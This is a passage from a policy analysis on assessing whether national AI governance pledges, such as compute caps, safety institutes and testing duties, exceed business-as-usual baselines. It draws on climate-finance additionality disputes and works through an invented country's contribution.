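A baseline drawn as a single line shows only whether a cap binds, while a range lets the analyst estimate how likely it is to bind. For example, the American cap of 10²⁸ FLOP by the end of 2027 binds if the largest run would otherwise have grown by more than the break-even rate of about 3.35 times a year, so the analyst needs to estimate the probability that growth exceeds that rate.

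Growth multiplies, so it makes sense to treat the uncertainty as a matter of ratios. The lognormal distribution does this. It is an ordinary bell curve drawn on the logarithm of the growth rate, so growth 1.6 times above the middle value is as likely as growth 1.6 times below it. Suppose the middle value, or median, is fourfold growth a year, and the analyst is 90 percent sure that the true rate lies between 2.5 and 6.4. The calculation then takes three steps:

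1. In a bell curve, 90 percent of cases lie within 1.645 standard deviations of the middle. The natural logarithm of 1.6 is 0.47, and dividing by 1.645 gives a standard deviation of about 0.286.
2. The logarithm of 4 is 1.386 and that of 3.35 is 1.208, so the break-even rate lies 0.178 below the middle. That is 0.62 standard deviations.
3. In a bell curve, about 73 percent of cases lie above a point 0.62 standard deviations below the middle. The chance that the cap binds is therefore about 73 percent.

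If the median is threefold growth with the same spread, the break-even rate is above the median and the chance drops to about 35 percent. The table repeats these steps for four medians suggested by different evidence.

| Median growth a year | Evidence for it | 90% range | Chance that the cap binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | Sales of AI chips | 1.6–4.0 | 15% |
| 3× | The trend if runs stop getting longer, low estimate | 1.9–4.8 | 35% |
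| 4× | OpenAI's total computing power | 2.5–6.4 | 73% |
| 5× | The largest language models since 2020 | 3.1–8.0 | 92% |

The spread is an assumption, since no dataset supplies it. Keeping the median at 4 and narrowing the range to 3.2–5 raises the chance to 91 percent, while widening it to 2–8 lowers it to 66 percent. Epoch AI's published interval for the largest models, 4 to 6 times a year, would give more than 99 percent, which is far too high because the interval leaves out the possibility that the trend changes.

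The starting value is also uncertain. The 73 percent falls to 36 percent if Grok 4 used half the estimated compute and rises to 95 percent if it used twice as much. Assuming a 90 percent chance that the estimate is within a factor of two gives about 70 percent overall.

The size of the cut also depends on where growth falls in this range. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year, the largest run reaches about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by the deadline. If it grows 6.4-fold, the largest run reaches about 5 × 10²⁸. The baseline therefore spans a factor of ten after two and a half years, and would span a factor of about 110 after five if the range of growth rates stayed the same. A government that publishes a single line for 2032 leaves out this uncertainty.

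### Indicators that disagree

The rows for chip sales and for the largest language models give chances of 15 and 92 percent. An analyst who trusts both equally could average them and report 54 percent. That is defensible as betting odds, but readers would take it for mild doubt about one forecast, when two kinds of evidence point firmly in opposite directions. The figures differ because the largest runs have been taking a growing share of the world's chips, and analysts can investigate whether that will continue until the end of 2027.

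Averaging is harder to defend when the indicators measure different things. Suppose reviewers express the depth of each pledge as a percentage of its baseline, for two countries:

| Depth of pledge on | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | 0% | 30% |
| Models tested before release | 60% | 30% |
| Institute funding | 30% | 30% |
| Average | 30% | 30% |

Both countries get the same composite score, although Country A has accepted no limit on training. Counting training twice would lower A's score to 22.5 percent and leave B's at 30, so the ranking depends on the choice of weights. A government can also raise its average by adding pledges on whatever is easiest to meet. The score also leaves out uncertainty, though analysts may know institute funding to within a few percent and training compute only to within a factor of ten. A table keeps these differences visible,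 and a reader who cares mainly about training can look at that row.

### When the range is too wide for a verdict

A reviewer can sometimes judge a pledge even when the baseline is very uncertain. Korea's original limit of 569 million tonnes was 30 percent below Korea's own baseline and 16 percent below PBL's. A reviewer in 2012 could have said with some confidence that the pledge required a real cut from business as usual, and that the size of the cut was in dispute.

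The cap of 10²⁸ FLOP is different because its chance of binding is above 50 percent under some credible medians and below 50 percent under others. Reviewers could agree in advance to call a pledge binding only if its chance of binding is above 80 percent under every credible baseline, and empty only if it is below 20 percent under all of them. Under this rule, they would call the cap neither binding nor empty. The thresholds are arbitrary, but fixing them early stops anyone from adjusting them to suit a particular government.

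Negotiators can use that result before they sign. If they lowered the cap to 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the break-even rate would fall to about 2.1. The cap would then have about a 91 percent chance of binding if the median is threefold growth, and 99 percent if it is fourfold. Negotiators would no longer need to settle which median is right, but the American government would be accepting a much stricter limit.

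Some governments may prefer that reviewers reach no verdict. If missing data usually leads reviewers to conclude "we cannot tell", a state whose cap requires nothing beyond business as usual has a reason to keep its developers' plans confidential. Reviewers could remove that reason by using the credible baseline that makes a pledge look weakest, which for a cap is the lowest one, whenever a government withholds data it could have provided. This rule would be unfair to governments that lack the skills to produce the data, and not all of these are poor. Korea told UN reviewers in 2015 that its officials needed practical training in uncertainty analysis. Reviewers would have to distinguish governments that can't estimate their range from those that won't, and offer the former help before applying the rule.

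## Finding old plans in new pledges

Reviewers who can't agree on a forecast can still check whether a government had already decided, funded or begun what it now promises. They need a record made before the pledge and a fixed set of questions to ask afterwards. The best evidence on how such checks work and fail comes from a long dispute over climate aid.

### "New and additional"

At the Copenhagen climate summit of December 2009, developed countries promised poorer ones "new and additional" money, approaching $30 billion for 2010 to 2012 and $100 billion a year by 2020. They never agreed what the money had to be additional to. *Baseline for trust* (Stadelmann, Roberts and Huq, 2010) reported that poorer countries feared donors would relabel or divert existing aid. *Keeping a Big Promise* compared eight possible baselines and found that, depending on the baseline, anywhere from 0 to 100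 percent of the money promised for 2010 to 2012 could count as new. It considered only two of them viable. One counts only money from new sources, and the other counts aid above a business-as-usual projection fixed in advance.

Donors adopted neither baseline, so later researchers had to pick their own. Hattle (2023), in *Seeing Double*, a report for the charity CARE Denmark, applied two baselines to the $295 billion of public climate finance that 23 wealthy countries reported for 2011 to 2020. Only $20 billion, or 7 percent, was in addition to the old commitment to give 0.7 percent of national income as aid. Measured against each country's aid in 2009, $141 billion, or 48 percent, was new. All of Switzerland's climate finance was new by the 2009 baseline, and none was new by the 0.7 percent baseline.

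Neither baseline estimates what donors would have given without the Copenhagen promise. Most donors never reached 0.7 percent, so under that baseline a country that raised its aid from 0.3 to 0.4 percent because of Copenhagen would get no credit. The 2009 baseline can give too much credit. Suppose a donor gave $10 billion in 2009, would have given $12 billion in 2020 anyway, and actually gave $13 billion, of which it called $3 billion climate finance. The 2009 baseline would count all $3 billion as new, although the donor gave only $1 billion more than it would have without the promise.

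A calculation by the Center for Global Development, a think tank, uses the donors' reported total without checking individual projects. Public climate finance reached $94.2 billion in 2022, but total aid had risen by only $67.2 billion since 2009, so about $27 billion must have come out of existing aid. Gabbatiss (2024), in *Rich countries met $100bn climate-finance goal by ‘relabelling existing aid’*, also quotes a campaigner who points out that diverting aid isn't always bad, such as when it moves from fossil fuels to clean energy. Unlike relabelling, which puts the same project under a new heading, diverting aid changes what gets built.

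Britain relabelled aid openly enough for others to measure it. The government had pledged £11.6 billion of climate finance, and in October 2023 it changed how it counted that finance. Carbon Brief's *UK ‘double counting’ £500m of aid for war-torn countries as climate finance* puts the reclassified aid at £1.7 billion, including £215 million that civil servants found by reviewing existing projects. ICAI, Britain's aid watchdog, concluded in *UK aid’s international climate finance commitments* that the government needed these changes to meet its pledge, and that they gave developing countries no extra money. A government that promised $100 million for AI safety research could similarly count existing cybersecurity grants towards that pledge. An analyst can correct for this by recalculating every later total with the definition that applied at the base date.

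### Recoding the donors' reports

Several teams have checked donors' labels project by project. Members of the aid committee of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) give each project a score called a Rio marker. The score is 2 if climate is the principal objective, 1 if it is a significant objective, and 0 if it is not an objective. In theory, donors would not have funded a project marked 2 without its climate objective, but would have funded a project marked 1 anyway in some form. Development Initiatives' *Climate finance* found that the vast majority of the growth in reported climate finance came from projects marked 1, while spending on those marked 2 grew about as fast as aid in general.

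Michaelowa and Michaelowa (2010), in *Coding Error or Statistical Embellishment?*, examined almost 637,000 aid projects from 21 donors between 1995 and 2008. They searched the descriptions for climate keywords, read the matches by hand, and then reviewed 8,854 projects that donors had marked as climate-related but that were missing from their own list. Of the 10,414 projects with a climate marker, 4,321 concerned climate change, 3,226 clearly did not, and 2,867 had descriptions too vague to judge. The marked projects included a Belgian film festival and a tobacco-control project from New Zealand.

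The error rate in this study is 31 percent if donors get the benefit of the doubt in doubtful cases and 59 percent if they don't. At the time, the marker officially covered only efforts to limit emissions, and on that strict reading 73 percent of the marked projects did not qualify. The paper also tested whether the mistakes were random, and found that political factors systematically influenced donors' coding. An analyst of AI pledges should therefore not expect a government's labelling mistakes to cancel out.

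For *Assessing the credibility of how climate adaptation aid projects are categorised* (2017), Weikmans, Roberts and colleagues read the title and description of all 5,200 projects that donors had marked for 2012 as helping countries adapt to climate change. They found no explicit adaptation purpose in 66 percent of them, including the redevelopment of a resort on the Pacific island of Niue. Another 8 percent had too little information to classify. Donors had claimed $10.1 billion in adaptation aid, of which the researchers accepted only $2.35 billion. More than half of all the projects were environmental projects without an adaptation component, which suggests that many officials were confused about the category.

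The OECD had objected to earlier studies of this kind, saying that donors may know more about a project than its short public description contains. Weikmans and colleagues accept that this also limits their results, but reply that the marker's rules require the project documents to state the objective explicitly.

Borst, Wencker and Niekler (2022), in *Using Text Classification with a Bayesian Correction for Estimating Overreporting*, estimated how much the missing information matters. They trained a language model to imitate the coding by Weikmans and colleagues, then ran it on a small set of projects that experts had already judged using detailed project information. The model classified 54 percent of these projects as overstated, while the experts classified 22 percent that way. From this they calculated a correction factor of 0.43, which allows for the small sample. On 46,280 projects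 from five large donors, the model's uncorrected overstatement rate was 75 percent. Multiplying by 0.43 gave 32 percent, with a 95 percent interval of 20 to 48.

The correction assumes that the small sample resembles the whole database, which nobody has shown. Even so, an analyst who works only from public summaries will probably call too many claims old or empty. Climate Change AI's *Using Machine Learning to Track International Climate Finance* (2022) describes another model that also used only project descriptions. It was run on 2.7 million of them, and its estimate of climate finance for 2016 to 2019 was about 64 percent below the official figures. National AI pledges will be few enough for people to read each one and ask the government for the documents behind it.

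### The dated record

An analyst collects documents dated from well before the pledge up to the base date. These have to include the government's strategies, budgets, laws and contracts; companies' guidance to investors and planning applications; and developers' safety frameworks and any agreements to let outsiders test models. For each plan, the analyst records the date of the decision, the amount, the deadline, the scope, and how far the plan had progressed from speech to spending.

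The analyst should save a copy of each document instead of a link. Wang and colleagues found that AI companies often withdraw documents from their websites and place others several layers deep in the site. The record should also include searches that found nothing, such as "no line for an AI institute in the 2026 budget", because a later claim that something is new depends on that absence. Decisions made between the base date and the pledge should go on a separate list.

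### Five questions

Once the government has published its pledge, the analyst splits it into claims that can each be true or false on their own. "We will open a $20 million institute by 2027" contains three, since the institute, its budget and its opening date may have different histories. Wang and colleagues used the exact words of the White House commitments for each of their indicators, which is a good habit because a paraphrase can make a claim sound stronger or weaker. The analyst then puts the same questions to every claim:

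1. Was it announced before the base date? A "yes" sends the analyst to the exact text of the earlier announcement, because governments often repeat part of an old promise and add to it.
2. Was it funded or contracted by then? Plans and approvals can differ a lot. A request that ICAI (2025) answered cites an internal document in which 89 to 92 percent of Britain's £11.6 billion was already planned but only 68 percent approved. The gap is worth about £2.4 to 2.8 billion.
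3. Is any quantity, date or scope stricter than before? If so, only the difference can be new.
4. Does the state control it? If private firms decide, the analyst looks for the permit, subsidy or law through which the government could have changed their decision.
5. Does the outcome leave the baseline range? When the government signs, the analyst uses the outcome it promises, and repeats the question later with the outcome it achieves.

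A stricter target can still produce an outcome within the business-as-usual range. When governments were negotiating a successor to the $100 billion climate finance goal, Mitchell and Wickstead (2024) argued in *Baselines for the New Climate Goal* that $200 billion a year would be a "no-ambition" target, although it was twice the old one.

The answers lead to one of four verdicts. A claim is old if the promised outcome would occur under every baseline in the range. A limit that nobody had proposed before is therefore still old if no developer would have reached it. A claim is new if the record contains no funded plan for it, the government has some means of bringing it about, and the outcome lies outside the whole range. It is partly new if the record contains part of it and the rest lies outside the range. The verdict is "cannot tell" if the outcome lies beyond some credible baselines but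 not others, or if the government withholds the documents needed to answer.

Most verdicts depend on the question about the range, but the others are useful because people who disagree about a forecast can usually agree on whether a budget contained a line for an institute. The early questions also split a claim into parts, so that a government that added $5 million doesn't get credit for $20 million.

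Reviewers will probably judge many pledges to be partly new. An analyst quoted in Devex's *What counts as new climate financing* said that climate pledges often restated or renamed past commitments "but with some added resources". A reviewer who could only choose between "old" and "new" would have to misdescribe such pledges.

### An invented country's contribution

Suppose that a country called Arvenia files this contribution in New York in May 2027:

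1. No developer will train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP in Arvenia before the end of 2029.
2. Firms will invest $12 billion in Arvenian AI data centres by the end of 2030.
3. An AI safety institute will open by the end of 2027 with $20 million a year.
4. From 2029, no company may sell access to a new model above 10²⁶ FLOP in Arvenia unless the institute has tested it.
5. Developers must report serious AI incidents to the government within 72 hours.

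The analyst chose 30 June 2026 as the base date, a week before the Geneva dialogue, and closed the record then. It contains these entries:

| Date | Source | Content |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | National AI strategy | The government will "explore" model testing |
| November 2025 | Act of parliament | Incidents reported within 72 hours, from January 2027 |
| March 2026 | Cabinet decision | Safety institute to open in mid-2028 |
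| April 2026 | Budget | $15 million a year for the institute until 2030 |
| By June 2026 | Company statements and contracts | $9 billion of data centres, $5 billion of it under contract |
| June 2026 | Developer's technical report | Largest training run in the country so far, 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

The five lines contain seven claims:

| Claim | Announced before? | Funded or contracted? | Stricter? | State control? | Outside the range? | Verdict |
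|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of 10²⁷ FLOP | No | Does not apply | Yes, no earlier limit | Yes | For some growth rates | Cannot tell |
| $12 billion of investment | $9 billion | $5 billion | $3 billion more | One power line | Yes, by $1–7 billion | Partly new |
| A safety institute | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Old |
| $20 million a year | $15 million | $15 million | $5 million more | Yes | Yes, by $5 million | Partly new |
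| Opening by end of 2027 | For mid-2028 | Yes | Six months earlier | Yes | Yes | New |
| Testing before sale | Only as an idea | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | New |
| Incident reports | Yes | In law | No | Yes | No | Old |

The compute cap is the only claim nobody can judge yet. If the largest run grows 2.5-fold a year over the 3.5 years from mid-2026 to the end of 2029, it reaches 4.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the cap constrains nobody. At fivefold growth it reaches 5.6 × 10²⁷, more than five times the limit. The cap is 50 times the size of the largest run in mid-2026, so it constrains developers only if growth exceeds 50^(1 ÷ 3.5), or about 3.1-fold a year.

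Planning files might settle the verdict on the cap. At the speed per chip implied by Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, a nine-month run of 10²⁷ FLOP needs about 75,000 H100 chips. If no site planned in Arvenia could hold that many by 2029, the cap requires nothing and the verdict changes to "old". An analyst judging the whole contribution should exclude from this check any data centre that depends on the investment pledge, since it would not exist in the baseline.

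The investment baseline runs from $5 billion, if firms build only what they had contracted, to $11 billion, if they build everything they had announced plus $2 billion of unannounced projects. The promised total of $12 billion is therefore $1 billion to $7 billion above the baseline. The $3 billion promised beyond the announced projects is for a site that needs a power line, which the government approved in February 2027 for the contribution. If firms have spent only $10 billion by the end of 2030, the outcome will fall inside the baseline range, and a reviewer could not tell whether the pledge achieved anything.

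The testing duty is new. The 2025 strategy mentioned testing, but only as an idea to explore, which committed nobody to it. Suppose that without the duty, developers would offer 15 new models above the threshold in Arvenia in 2029, and the institute would test at most four under voluntary agreements. With the duty, the institute would test 11 even if developers withdrew four models to avoid the tests. The main risk is that parliament, which has to pass the law, rejects the bill. The pledge would still count as new, but it would have no effect.

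Two people should answer the questions separately and publish their disagreements. With seven claims and five questions about each, each person would give 35 answers. Wang and colleagues agreed about 76 percent of the time before discussion. At that rate, the two people would disagree on eight or nine answers.

Reviewers should not turn the table into a score, because the new claims differ greatly in size. Of the two new claims among the seven, one is a six-month gain on a small institute, and the other would regulate every leading developer that sells in the country. Reviewers should state the size of the new part in each verdict, such as "$5 million a year".

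### What statistics can add

Statistical tests need no access to a government's files. An interrupted time series fits a trend to the years before a pledge and tests whether the level or slope changed afterwards. In its simplest form, the analyst extends the old trend and checks whether later results fall outside the range that chance would produce. For a straight line fitted to *n* observations, the 95 percent range extends on either side of the forecast by

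*t* × *s* × √(1 + 1/*n* + (*x*₀ − *x̄*)² ÷ Σ(*x* − *x̄*)²)

Here *s* is the typical scatter of past results around the line, *x*₀ is the forecast year, *x̄* is the average of the past years, and *t* is a multiplier that is larger when there are fewer observations.

Suppose a country has five yearly figures for its largest training run, and they scatter by about 25 percent around the trend, or 0.1 on a base-10 logarithmic scale. For a forecast two years past the last figure, *t* is 3.18 and the root is √(1 + 0.2 + 1.6), so the margin is 0.53, a factor of 3.4 in either direction. On the central trend, the American cap of 10²⁸ FLOP would cut the largest run by a factor of 2.7, which is too small a cut for this test to detect. Ten yearly figures would reduce the margin to a factor of about 2, but developers trained very different systems ten years ago, so the longer series is more likely to contain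 a trend break. The test also can't separate the pledge's effect from that of a chip shortage in the same year.

Comparing a country with similar ones accounts for shocks that affect them all. If Arvenia's spending on AI testing rises by $8 million after its pledge, and spending in comparable countries without a pledge rises by $5 million, the estimated effect is $3 million. This assumes that Arvenia's spending would also have risen by $5 million without the pledge. To see whether the $3 million could be due to chance, analysts pretend that each comparison country made the pledge, calculate its "effect" in the same way, and count how many are at least as large as Arvenia's.

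With *N* comparison countries, the strongest result this test can give is 1 in *N* + 1, so reaching the usual standard of 1 in 20 takes 19 countries. For frontier training, China is the only state comparable with the United States, so the best possible result is 1 in 2. The two also react to each other's pledges. More countries have safety institutes, but if most governments file contributions in the same month, few are left for comparison, and those that don't file probably differ from the rest.

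Statistical tests work better where a country supplies many cases. Michaelowa and Michaelowa could test for political influence because they had hundreds of thousands of projects. An analyst might do something similar with planning applications or the dates of government announcements. Suppose a government normally makes four AI announcements a month. If these arrive independently at a steady rate, the chance of a month with none is about 2 percent, and the chance of a month with ten or more is below 1 percent. A month with none just before the base date and a crowded month just after it would suggest that officials had held announcements back. But ministries also save up news for budgets and summits, so the pattern could have an innocent explanation.

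### Mistakes and gaming

An analyst who has found several old plans may become too quick to discount others. A restated plan can still be worth something if the government brings its date forward, as with Arvenia's institute, or if the plan survives a change of government. Suppose that Arvenia had elected a new government in January 2027, and that the winning party had promised before the base date to repeal the incident-reporting law. The law is old, but its survival would not be business as usual. If repeal had a 60 percent chance, a baseline that included the law unchanged would be too high, as would one that included a safety practice developers were about to drop. The analyst should save party manifestos along with the laws.

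The test also penalizes openness. A government that consults the public a year before it files puts its plans on the record, so they look less new than those of a government that drafts in secret. An early base date reduces the problem, but it helps less in later rounds because governments can anticipate them. As a partial remedy, a government could register an unfunded idea as intended for its next contribution, so that the early announcement doesn't count against it. Anything with a budget line would have to be excluded, or ministries would register their whole spending plans.

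Governments may also delay plans so that they look new. If Arvenia's ministers had kept the institute quiet until May 2027, the answer to "announced before?" would have been "no". The April 2026 budget line would still have shown that the plan already existed, unless they had delayed that too. Job advertisements, leases and tenders can also reveal an unannounced plan. Delay can do more harm than the false credit, because an institute that costs $15 million a year and opens nine months late loses more than $11 million of work.

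Confidential plans are the hardest to find. Carbon Brief obtained the analysis behind Britain's £1.7 billion only through a freedom of information request. On 27 September 2024, ICAI received the request for the documents on planned and approved spending, and almost four months later it replied that it was withholding them. Analysts should therefore send such requests soon after the base date rather than wait for the pledge.

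States could make this easier by each depositing a hash of the finance ministry's full spending plan on the base date. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one figure in the file produces a different code. The hash discloses nothing about the plan, but if reviewers later see the document, they can confirm that nobody has altered it since the base date. The hash doesn't help with the plans of private developers, who may never give a ministry anything in writing.
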